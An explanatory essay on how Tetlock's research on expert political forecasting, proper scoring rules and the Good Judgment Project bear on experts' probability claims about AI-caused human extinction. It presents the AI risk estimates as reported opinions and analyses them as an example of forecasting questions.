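# What research on expert political judgment implies for claims of authority on long-range risks

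## What does it mean to claim authority about a distant risk?

Research on expert political judgment measures how well specialists predict events in the fields they study. Researchers ask them for probabilities and later compare these with what happened. The best-known project is a twenty-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts had trouble beating simple statistical rules. Such results matter outside politics because governments also hear from specialists about unprecedented dangers decades away, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

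One such warning came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post that Axios reprinted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous.

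A listener needs grounds to believe that figure, and even if the listener believes it, a government needs different grounds to act on it. Both sets of grounds depend on exactly what the expert has asserted.

### Four kinds of claim

Hubinger's figure is a probability forecast because it states the chance that a precisely defined event happens by a given date. Many published figures do not meet this standard. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) notes that some researchers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Some experts decline to settle on a number. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave an answer that nobody can ever mark right or wrong: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added in the interview, which If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts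 on Catastrophe Scenarios* excerpts, that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

A forecast's horizon, the time between the forecast and the date by which its event must occur, matters as much as its probability. If a danger has the same chance f of striking in every period, the chance that it strikes at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A steady 10% per decade from 2026 therefore comes to about 54% by 2100. Hubinger would presumably reject the assumption of a steady chance, since he ties the danger to a particular development and not to the passage of time.

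That development is part of a causal mechanism, which is a different kind of claim. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low but worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising when AI systems help develop more powerful successors. This mechanism is incomplete because, as GDN Online observed, Hubinger did not explain how such systems would wipe people out. Readers can examine a mechanism step by step without waiting for the date in the forecast, and some analysts prefer to work that way. A team at the research organization RAND doubted that extinction probabilities help policymakers and instead set out to detail how AI could cause extinction, as one member described in Scientific American.

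An expert may also assert a conditional. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently (quoted in Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He could be right even if the chance of disaster is tiny, because people might never build superintelligence, or might solve alignment first. Conditionals are also what policymakers most need. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would shift that chance. Official advice can describe what would happen if developers kept using their current methods, without giving a probability. Britain's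 AI Security Institute did this when it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Finally, some claims are judgments about what matters most. Coxon's remark comes close to one. It ranks dangers, but a reader will easily take it as a ranking of tasks, and the two rankings can differ because a smaller danger may take far fewer resources to reduce. How much people now alive should give up for people not yet born is a moral question, and training in machine learning gives no one special preparation for answering it. Sarma and colleagues point out more generally that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions because their objectives and tolerance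 for risk differ.

A good forecasting record is direct evidence for an expert's estimate of how likely a risk is. It gives some indirect support to their account of the mechanism, and less to their claim about what an intervention would do, since a person can foresee events well without knowing how to change them. It gives no support to their moral weighting.

### Believing an expert and obeying one

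A person has epistemic authority on a subject when their standing gives others reason to believe what they say about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply it to new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without deserving it, and laypeople cannot see whether someone has the true beliefs that expertise requires. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to proceed when experts conflict: assess the issue oneself, or assess the people testifying. It calls the first extremely unpromising because the experts are assumed to know more. Goldman takes the second approach and lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias,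 and track records.

The list gives a layperson little help in assessing Hubinger's figure. Much of the argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, so a layperson cannot tell whether the premises are true and can at best notice which side keeps leaving objections unanswered. Colleagues do agree with Hubinger, but Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that their number should persuade nobody. People who share an employer and a reading list are arguably not fully independent witnesses either. Credentials are evidence of knowledge about AI systems, but it is an open question whether they are evidence of any skill at forecasting. The evidence about interests is mixed, since critics described a company inflating its valuation with talk of danger, whereas Coxon gave up a job to give the same warning. The remaining kind of evidence is the track record,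 which is appealing because a layperson who cannot follow a specialist's reasoning can still see whether the predicted event took place.

Political authority is a right to decide for others, and knowledge alone does not confer it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing to ruling the expert/boss fallacy, and asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than the patient, yet the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund does not deny that some people know better than others what a government should do. He argues that coercion needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view (he excludes, roughly, the crazy and the vicious), and that people with such views can doubt who the experts are. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy*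 (2006), he applies this argument to the suggestion that economists should have more votes because they know best. His objection requires only that some reasonable citizens could have doubts about the economists, whether or not those doubts are sound.

Giving economists extra votes would be a mild form of epistocracy, in which those who know more rule or have extra political power. Landa and Pevnick (2019) set out two standard objections to it. Citizens will reasonably disagree about who knows more, and even if they agreed, the people they picked might have biases, perhaps unintentional, that spoil their decisions. On AI, the experts themselves disagree. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that Estlund's argument against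 epistocracy does not rule out every version, but also that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater political authority.

Officials more often request estimates from experts and then decide for themselves, and few of the people who warn about AI are asking to govern. For example, a provision that Congress enacted in December 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report "expert estimates" of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. Congress wanted numbers for particular threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". RAND (2024), which covered six threats including AI, accordingly promised estimates of likelihood "where feasible".

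Legislators ask for such estimates because they have little else to go on. A cost-benefit calculation needs a probability, and there are no past human extinctions to count the way an insurer counts house fires. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that many protective measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, given plausible estimates of the risk, but the result depends heavily on those estimates. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of some danger. If the danger is 10%, the programme reduces it by one percentage point. If the danger is only 0.1%, the reduction is a hundredth of a point, and the sum worth spending is a hundred times smaller. Experts who supply the probability can therefore steer a decision they have no right to make, so it matters how anyone checks a probability.

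### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score forecasts on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcomes are known. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use two scoring rules. One is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

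Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but announces f, the score they should expect is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest (best) when f equals p. Overstating or understating their confidence therefore worsens their score on average. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper."

The log score is also proper. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. The two rules treat ordinary mistakes similarly but differ when q is near zero.

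| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

For rare disasters the choice of rule matters a good deal. Someone who answers 0% to a hundred questions about catastrophes, one of which then occurs, earns an average Brier score of 0.01, which looks superb. The log score for the same answers is infinitely bad. (Tetlock and colleagues avoid infinities by treating a forecast of 0% as 1%.)

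An average score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination, which Tetlock and colleagues measure as "refinement", is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If three of ten shaky governments fall within a year, an analyst who gave each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but she has not told readers which governments were more likely to fall. Her Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. A second analyst gave 60% to five governments, including the three that fell, and 0% to the other five. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.12 because he partly separated the governments that fell from those that survived.

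The 30% in this example is the base rate: how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. Researchers compare forecasters with simple rules called baselines, such as always forecasting the base rate or always forecasting "no change". An expert who cannot beat these rules may know a great deal, but that knowledge is not improving the forecasts. A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Writing about the spread of nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues point out that a researcher can shrink the base rate just by counting all 200-odd states, including Iceland and Fiji, instead of the few with some plausible route to a bomb. Extinction by AI has no past cases, so any base rate for it has to come from a class that somebody has chosen by analogy.

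### How little one outcome proves

Suppose humanity survives the decade. Hubinger's forecast, read as exactly 10%, would get a Brier score of 0.01, and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would get 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, but the difference between them is almost worthless as evidence. Survival had a 90% chance on Hubinger's view and a 99% chance on the sceptic's, so it favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Thirty-two independent questions of the same sort would have to pass without a disaster before the ratio exceeded 20 to 1. If the disaster had happened, the ratio would have been 10 to 1 in Hubinger's favour, but nobody would have been alive to calculate it.

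Whatever the subject, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. When an event given 90% fails to happen, the forecaster takes a score of 0.81, yet a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get that score on one in ten of their 90% forecasts. Calibration and discrimination can be measured only across many resolved forecasts. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration on artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. For now, anyone deciding how far to trust a forecaster of extinction must look at how forecasters have done on other questions, and the fullest early record of that kind comes from politics.

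## How accurate were the experts in Tetlock's twenty-year study?

Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had lost power by the end of that first round, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in 2017. Most of the project's forecasts came due by 2003, and Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005; second edition 2017).

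The participants were 284 people whose work involved some forecasting. They were anonymous volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*).

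A typical question offered three outcomes, roughly "less", "the same" and "more". One might ask whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Another might ask whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain at the next election. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 2, 5 and 3 meant chances of 20%, 50% and 30%. Most questions covered events one, three or five years away. Tetlock also asked a few about events 10 and 25 years away, but these were not central to the design.

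Published counts of the forecasts differ widely. Gardner and Tetlock give about 28,000 and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) about 29,000, while *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives 82,361. Most of the gap comes from the question format. Each question produced three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450, so the largest figure evidently counts single probabilities and the smaller ones count answered questions. Each expert answered nearly a hundred questions on average. Many experts answered the same questions, so the forecasts covered far fewer separate events, and one surprise could make many forecasts wrong at once.

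### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The crudest assigns every option the same probability, which is 33% on a three-way question. He called it the dart-throwing chimp, but it is harder to beat than the nickname suggests. On a three-way question it gets a Brier score of 0.22 per option, where lower is better, while someone who threw a dart and put 100% on whichever option it hit would average 0.44. The baseline requires no knowledge of politics, but it avoids the large penalties for confident wrong answers, so an expert needs restraint as well as knowledge to beat it.

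Other baselines used past data. Some forecast the base rate, while others, called extrapolation rules, forecast that the latest trend in each case would continue. The most elaborate were statistical models called generalized autoregressive distributed lag models, which estimate a variable's next value from its own past values and those of related variables. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the results on a scale where higher is better and the average expert is at zero.

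| Forecaster or rule | Basis of the forecast | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models | Past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation | Recent trend continues, with a moderate bet | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | Recent trend continues, with a heavy bet | 0.025 |
| Average expert | Personal judgment | 0 |
| Contemporary base rate | Frequencies that include the period being forecast | 0 |
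| "Chimp" | Equal chances | −0.01 |
| Recent base rate, restrictive | Past frequencies in a narrow reference class | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, expansive | Past frequencies in a broad reference class | −0.045 |

In Tetlock's study, the average expert scored 0.01 better than chance and 0.07 worse than the statistical models. The best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average.

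The experts did better against base rates than their reputation suggests. They beat both base-rate rules that relied only on the recent past. They tied with the contemporary base rate, which nobody could have used at the time because it draws on frequencies from years that had not yet happened. Even the "chimp" strategy of assigning equal probability to every outcome beat the two usable base-rate rules, and the rule with the broader reference class did worst of all. The accuracy of a base rate therefore depends on the cases used to calculate it. Replacing an expert's estimate of an unprecedented danger with a frequency from loosely similar cases could make the forecast worse.

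Comparison with extrapolation makes the experts look worst, because extrapolation needs no hindsight and hardly any skill. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts had trouble beating it on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Part of the reason is that people expect too much change. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts gave too little probability to the status quo. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the error reverses over long periods, when people expect less change than eventually comes.

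Formal rules have limits too. Gardner and Tetlock warn that even sophisticated algorithms tend to work well until they suddenly fail, and they cite Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. A statistical model also needs a series of past values. Economic growth is measured every quarter, but a first-ever event has no past values, so the method that outperformed the experts by the most can't be used to forecast it.

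### How much did knowledge help?

Tetlock had experts answer questions both inside and outside their own fields. He could then compare domain experts, who had advanced training or professional work in a question's subject, with "dilettantes," who were accomplished professionals in another subject. The two groups were about equally accurate. A specialist on the Soviet Union, for example, could expect little advantage on Soviet questions over a colleague who worked on Latin America and read the news.

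Domain experts were also more prone than dilettantes to overpredict change, and one of Tetlock's side experiments suggests why. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked participants how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should when only one outcome can happen. When he divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving separatist election victories, referendum results and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. Each scenario made its outcome seem more likely. LeCompte reports that the effect was stronger for experts than for dilettantes, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. A specialist can think of more ways for a government to fall, and each adds to the estimate. Anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe by working through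 the detailed ways it could happen risks overestimating it for the same reason.

The experts' knowledge was still of some use. They did far better than the Berkeley psychology undergraduates Tetlock also tested. The students did worse than random guessing, as the economist Bryan Caplan stresses in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007). He calls this the only major comparison between experts and laypeople in Tetlock's book, and points out that Berkeley students are an elite by the standards of the general public.

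The two comparisons suggest that knowledge improves forecasts up to a point, after which more knowledge helps very little. Gardner and Tetlock put that point near the level of an attentive reader of a publication like *The Economist*. Beyond it, they write, the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and even Nobel Prizes is "not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero."

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information had no statistically significant relation to accuracy. This weakens the case for choosing between experts by their credentials, as Goldman allows laypeople to do. But nearly everyone in the sample was already highly educated and experienced, so the study can show only that still more education or experience made little difference. The students' results suggest that people with neither would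 do worse.

### Overconfidence

The experts' main failing was overconfidence. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time (about 27%, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner). Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts gave a 90% chance happened only about 70% of the time.

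These errors are large enough to cancel the benefit of real knowledge in an expert's score. Suppose an expert answers many yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence and is right on 70% of them. She knows something, since guessing would make her right on only half. Yet her average Brier score (lower is better) is (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% to everything. If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored 0.21. The log score penalizes her overconfidence more heavily, giving her an average of 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 from always saying 50%. An expert who only ties with the chimp may therefore still be worth consulting, if the listener discounts her stated confidence.

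The 15% figure is a warning to people who dismiss dangers as well as to people who predict them. Some of the zeros probably meant "very unlikely", since an expert who kept to whole numbers on the 0-to-10 scale had to round a 3% chance down to 0 or up to 10%. Even on that reading, events that deserved a zero should have happened less than 5% of the time. The coarse scale also meant that the study could not test whether experts can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and disputes about human extinction often depend on differences of that size.

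*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* found that fame was more strongly related to accuracy than any other fact about the experts' backgrounds. More famous experts were slightly less accurate, but the relation was not statistically significant. The link between media prominence and overconfidence is clearer, and Tetlock attributes it to how programmes choose guests. An expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who weighs the forces on each side and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. If Tetlock is right, the experts the public hears most are a biased sample of all experts, and a listener should not treat the vividness or frequency of a warning as evidence for it.

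Many of Tetlock's experts explained away their failed forecasts instead of becoming less confident. They said that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of safety. Any of these excuses may be sound in a particular case, but Collins notes that almost nobody offered the near-miss excuse on behalf of a rival whose prediction had failed. Some experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Writing down a probability and a date makes such selective memory harder, and the excuse that an event is merely late is most tempting when the original claim had no date.

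### Were the questions fair?

Caplan admired the book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he first objected to the choice of questions. Tetlock wrote in his methodological appendix that each question had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took a dumb question to be one whose answer is obvious to the typical expert in the field. He argued that leaving out such questions removed the subjects on which experts agree and are usually right. On this view, the study shows that experts are overconfident on controversial questions but doesn't cast doubt on their core findings.

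The choice of questions can decide the result. The expert who says 90% and is right 70% of the time ties with the chimp at 0.25. If she also answers an equal number of easy questions, saying 99% and always being right, her average falls to about 0.125, while the chimp's stays at 0.25. She now looks twice as good as chance, although her knowledge and her judgment on the hard questions haven't changed.

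Caplan's second complaint was that Tetlock, by dividing the possible answers into three sensible ranges, gave the chimp information it would otherwise have lacked. If he had instead split economic growth into a hundred bands, each one percentage point wide, from a 50% fall to a 50% rise, the chimp, which gives every option an equal chance, would have put just 1% on the correct one. Any economist would have ruled out nearly all the bands immediately.

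In later work, Tetlock and his colleagues defend asking hard questions, because everybody gets easy ones right and so they cannot reveal expertise. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), give the example of forecasting that Norway will not build nuclear weapons. They think researchers should look for a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are hard enough to separate forecasters but not so hard that skill doesn't help. They also concede that nobody has a settled way of finding that zone. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Judging political judgment* (2014), compare forecasting to predicting the weather, which is much easier in Phoenix than in St. Louis, so the same score can reflect very different skill. To grade questions by difficulty beforehand, raters would have to predict how unpredictable each event would be.

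Caplan's argument defends the experts well against the comparison with random guessing (the "chimp"), but much less well against the comparison with extrapolation. A rule that forecasts more of the same would also get most of the easy questions right, and the hundred bands would not be a problem for it, since it starts from last year's growth. Collins similarly accepts that the format helped the chimp, but regards extrapolation as the proper standard, by which the experts did poorly.

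Caplan's argument is stronger for core findings, because many of these are not forecasts of events. When economists agree that a tariff raises prices for consumers, they are describing a mechanism or making a conditional claim, and Tetlock's main questions tested neither. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are not very good at forecasting but are very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. Those skills matter a great deal to a government preparing for a new danger. But experts disagree about the probability that AI will destroy humanity, so it is one of the controversial questions on which Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident.

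### What people made of the chimp

The comparison with a chimp soon spread beyond the book. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* called the study "a devastating critique" of experts. During the debate over Britain's membership of the European Union, Michael Gove, a politician who wanted Britain to leave, said the country had had enough of experts. According to Tetlock, Gove cited *Expert Political Judgment* as a reason to doubt the expertise of the economists and officials on the other side.

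Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading of the book." He did not promise that the experts would be right about Brexit, but he thought it dangerous to ignore them completely. His results support him, since someone who stops listening to experts has to form a view in some other way, and the only laypeople in the study did worse than the experts. The findings favour extrapolation and statistical models over expert judgment where those are available, but they don't support replacing expert judgment with a politician's instinct.

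Tetlock and colleagues have since denied that the study showed experts to be no better than dart-tossing chimps, and they blame reviewers for exaggerating. In the 2024 commentary they go further and write that "individual forecasters outperformed chance across the board." That is hard to reconcile with Gardner and Tetlock's earlier account, in which one large group of experts, the hedgehogs, would have lost "rather soundly" to the chimp. The average expert did beat the chimp, but so narrowly that "barely better than chance" is a fair description of the average on these particular questions.

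The study's conditions also made good forecasting harder. The experts worked alone and anonymously, with nothing at stake, and Collins suspects that they gave many answers off the top of their heads. Gardner and Tetlock agree that individuals making subjective judgments in isolation are "hardly the ideal forecasting method." By contrast, David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made as part of their jobs, and found them well calibrated. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

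In their reply, Tetlock and Mellers gave several reasons why the two studies are hard to compare. The Canadian questions may have been easier, and the analysts had to answer to their superiors for their judgments. Almost all the Canadian forecasts (96%) had horizons of less than a year, whereas the experts in Tetlock's study did worst on long-term forecasts, often of five years or more. Even so, Tetlock and Mellers accepted that his study had not shown analysts to be miscalibrated beyond correction. An expert who must defend a forecast to a supervisor may well do better than the same expert filling in an anonymous questionnaire. It is less clear that accountability can improve a forecast about 2060, because the supervisor will have retired before the outcome is known.

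Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years, since it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy." Some readers took the study to prove this, and Tetlock has at times sounded close to agreeing. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he said that at five years it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimp, and that forecasters who manage it do no better than simple extrapolation. The study did show that accuracy fell as events grew more distant, for domain experts and others alike. The fall was steeper for some regions, periods and kinds of event than for others, so the five-year results can't be extended to a risk thirty years away by applying a single rate of decline.

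## Which forecasters did better, and over what horizons?

The experts in Tetlock's study differed in a consistent way that is not visible in the averages. Some did better than chance and others did worse, and their style of reasoning best separated the two groups. Tetlock used labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts "foxes" if they draw on many ideas and doubt themselves and "hedgehogs" if they apply one big idea with confidence. Political allegiance mattered much less. Conservatives did no better or worse than liberals, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock.

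### How Tetlock told foxes from hedgehogs

Tetlock gave the experts a questionnaire. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces 13 items from his appendix. One asks experts to place themselves on Berlin's hedgehog-fox scale. Others ask whether they agree that politics is "more cloudlike than clocklike", or that they dislike questions with many possible answers. Tetlock then used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together and weights each question by how closely it follows the shared pattern. In the blog's rescaled version, self-placement counts for 7 points, disliking questions with many possible answers for 6, and seeing so many options that it gets confusing for 1. Totals run from −54 for the purest hedgehog to 54 for the purest fox, so the labels mark two ends of a continuum.

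The scale records how experts describe their own habits. It can't show that a particular forecast is wrong. A hedgehog whose one big idea happens to be true may forecast very well.

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025 on a scale where the average expert scores zero. The chimp scored between them. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs was statistically significant at the 1% level, but smaller than the gap between foxes and the best statistical models. Foxes as a group also did worse than both extrapolation rules. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%.

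Collins notes that foxes did better on discrimination as well as calibration, so timid forecasts alone cannot explain their advantage. A better reason to doubt the result is that Tetlock tried many traits before settling on this one. It may have looked important by luck, so the result needed a test on new people.

### Why knowledge hurt the hedgehogs

The finding that specialists did no better than dilettantes combines two opposite effects. Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs did worse inside theirs. Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own field were especially weak, and LeCompte gives two explanations from the book. A rigid theory goes further wrong the further ahead an expert projects it, and hedgehogs' thinking becomes less flexible as they learn more.

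Experts committed to one theory can use their knowledge to defend it. Hedgehogs also overpredicted change more than foxes did. An expert whose theory implies that a regime will fall has little reason to give that outcome only a modest probability, and a five-year horizon leaves more time for it to happen.

Tetlock found a related difference in how experts learned. When their forecasts failed, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem prescribed given the new evidence, and hedgehogs by only 19%. When their forecasts succeeded, foxes revised theirs by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

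In a hypothetical case, an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 36%. The table applies Tetlock's percentages to this case.

| Confidence in the theory, starting from 80% | Bayes' theorem | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one failed forecast | 36% | 54% | 72% |
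| After one successful forecast | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| After a success and then a failure | 63% | 65% | 83% |

After one success and one failure, the hedgehog is more confident in the theory than at the start, although the two results together count against it. Years of experience with a mixed record could therefore make such an expert more confident without making them more accurate. The problem is worse for questions that will not resolve for decades, because experts have no failed forecasts to learn from in the meantime.

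### The case for bold forecasters

Defenders of hedgehogs say that average accuracy is the wrong test. Foxes tend to predict modest change or none, which is right in most years, but they may miss the rare upheaval that matters more than all the quiet years together. On this view, hedgehogs with a strong theory are often wrong but also foresee some of those upheavals.

Tetlock tested this defence by giving extra credit to experts who had put 0% or 100% on an outcome and been right. LeCompte reports that no reasonable amount of extra credit closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, because hedgehogs were wrong more often than right when they were boldest. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups and left the foxes ahead. Credit for near misses could close the gap only if it was implausibly generous.

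Forecasters who give rare events high probabilities score badly because those events usually don't happen. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. Over twenty years, a bold analyst puts the chance at 60% every year, a cautious analyst puts it at 5%, and the government collapses once. The bold analyst's average Brier score is 0.35 and the cautious analyst's is about 0.05 (lower is better). The log score penalizes the cautious analyst more for the year of the collapse, but the cautious analyst still does better, averaging 0.20 against 0.90. The public will probably remember the bold analyst for predicting the collapse. Yet a government that feared a collapse could have prepared for one based on the 5% forecast.

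The defence of hedgehogs is partly right, because a hedgehog who has worked out how an upheaval could happen may persuade cautious colleagues to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 5%, and that can be more useful than many accurate forecasts of calm. Tetlock scored each expert's own probabilities, so his study could not measure whether an expert improved other people's. It does suggest that listeners should take a hedgehog's idea seriously but give less weight to the probability the hedgehog attaches to it.

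Open-mindedness can also make forecasts worse. When Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios like those about Quebec, the hedgehogs dismissed the ones they disliked, and their scores stayed the same. The foxes considered them all, gave too much weight to unlikely ones and became less accurate.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock had shown that some experts forecast better than others, but not that anyone could pick good forecasters in advance or train them. The American intelligence agencies, embarrassed by their false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had reason to find out whether this was possible. In 2011 their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), began a four-year tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered as the Good Judgment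 Project.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the first two years, made by 743 people on 199 events. The participants were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were amateurs only in that forecasting politics was not their job.

The project randomly assigned people to different conditions, which let it measure whether those conditions caused differences in accuracy. Some people received training in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to start from comparable past cases, follow trends, average several estimates and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Others received training in imagining scenarios, or no training. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see what others believed, and some worked in teams of about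 15 who argued on a website. Probability training and teamwork each improved accuracy.

Other traits also correlated with accuracy, though the project could not assign them at random. Better forecasters scored higher on reasoning tests, knew more about politics, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. They were also more open-minded, which supports Tetlock's earlier finding in a new group of people. The support is indirect because the researchers grouped the fox scale with measures of open-mindedness and of need for closure, the wish for a definite answer. The scales overlap. In a report to one participant, the Good Judgment Project illustrated need for closure with two statements that also appear in Tetlock's fox–hedgehog questionnaire.

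Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams. *Book Review*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, points out that this cutoff is arbitrary, since any group of forecasters has a top 2% and nothing in the data suggests that superforecasters are a distinct kind of person.

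The superforecasters' success was too persistent to be explained by luck. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the status in the second year, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65. Some of this persistence probably came from the elite teams, since working in a team improved forecasts, but a large part must be skill.

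Superforecasters made fine distinctions between probabilities and paid more attention to time horizons, and both habits matter for questions about distant risks. Rounding their probabilities to the nearest 5% or 10% made the forecasts less accurate, so the fine distinctions carried information that the coarse scale in Tetlock's first study would have lost. Ordinary forecasters tend to give much the same chance of a war within five years as within fifteen, and superforecasters did this much less.

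The project also improved accuracy by combining many people's answers into aggregate forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. A common formula turns an average p into p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%. Extremizing makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. If everyone has read the same papers, it makes the forecast more confident without good reason.

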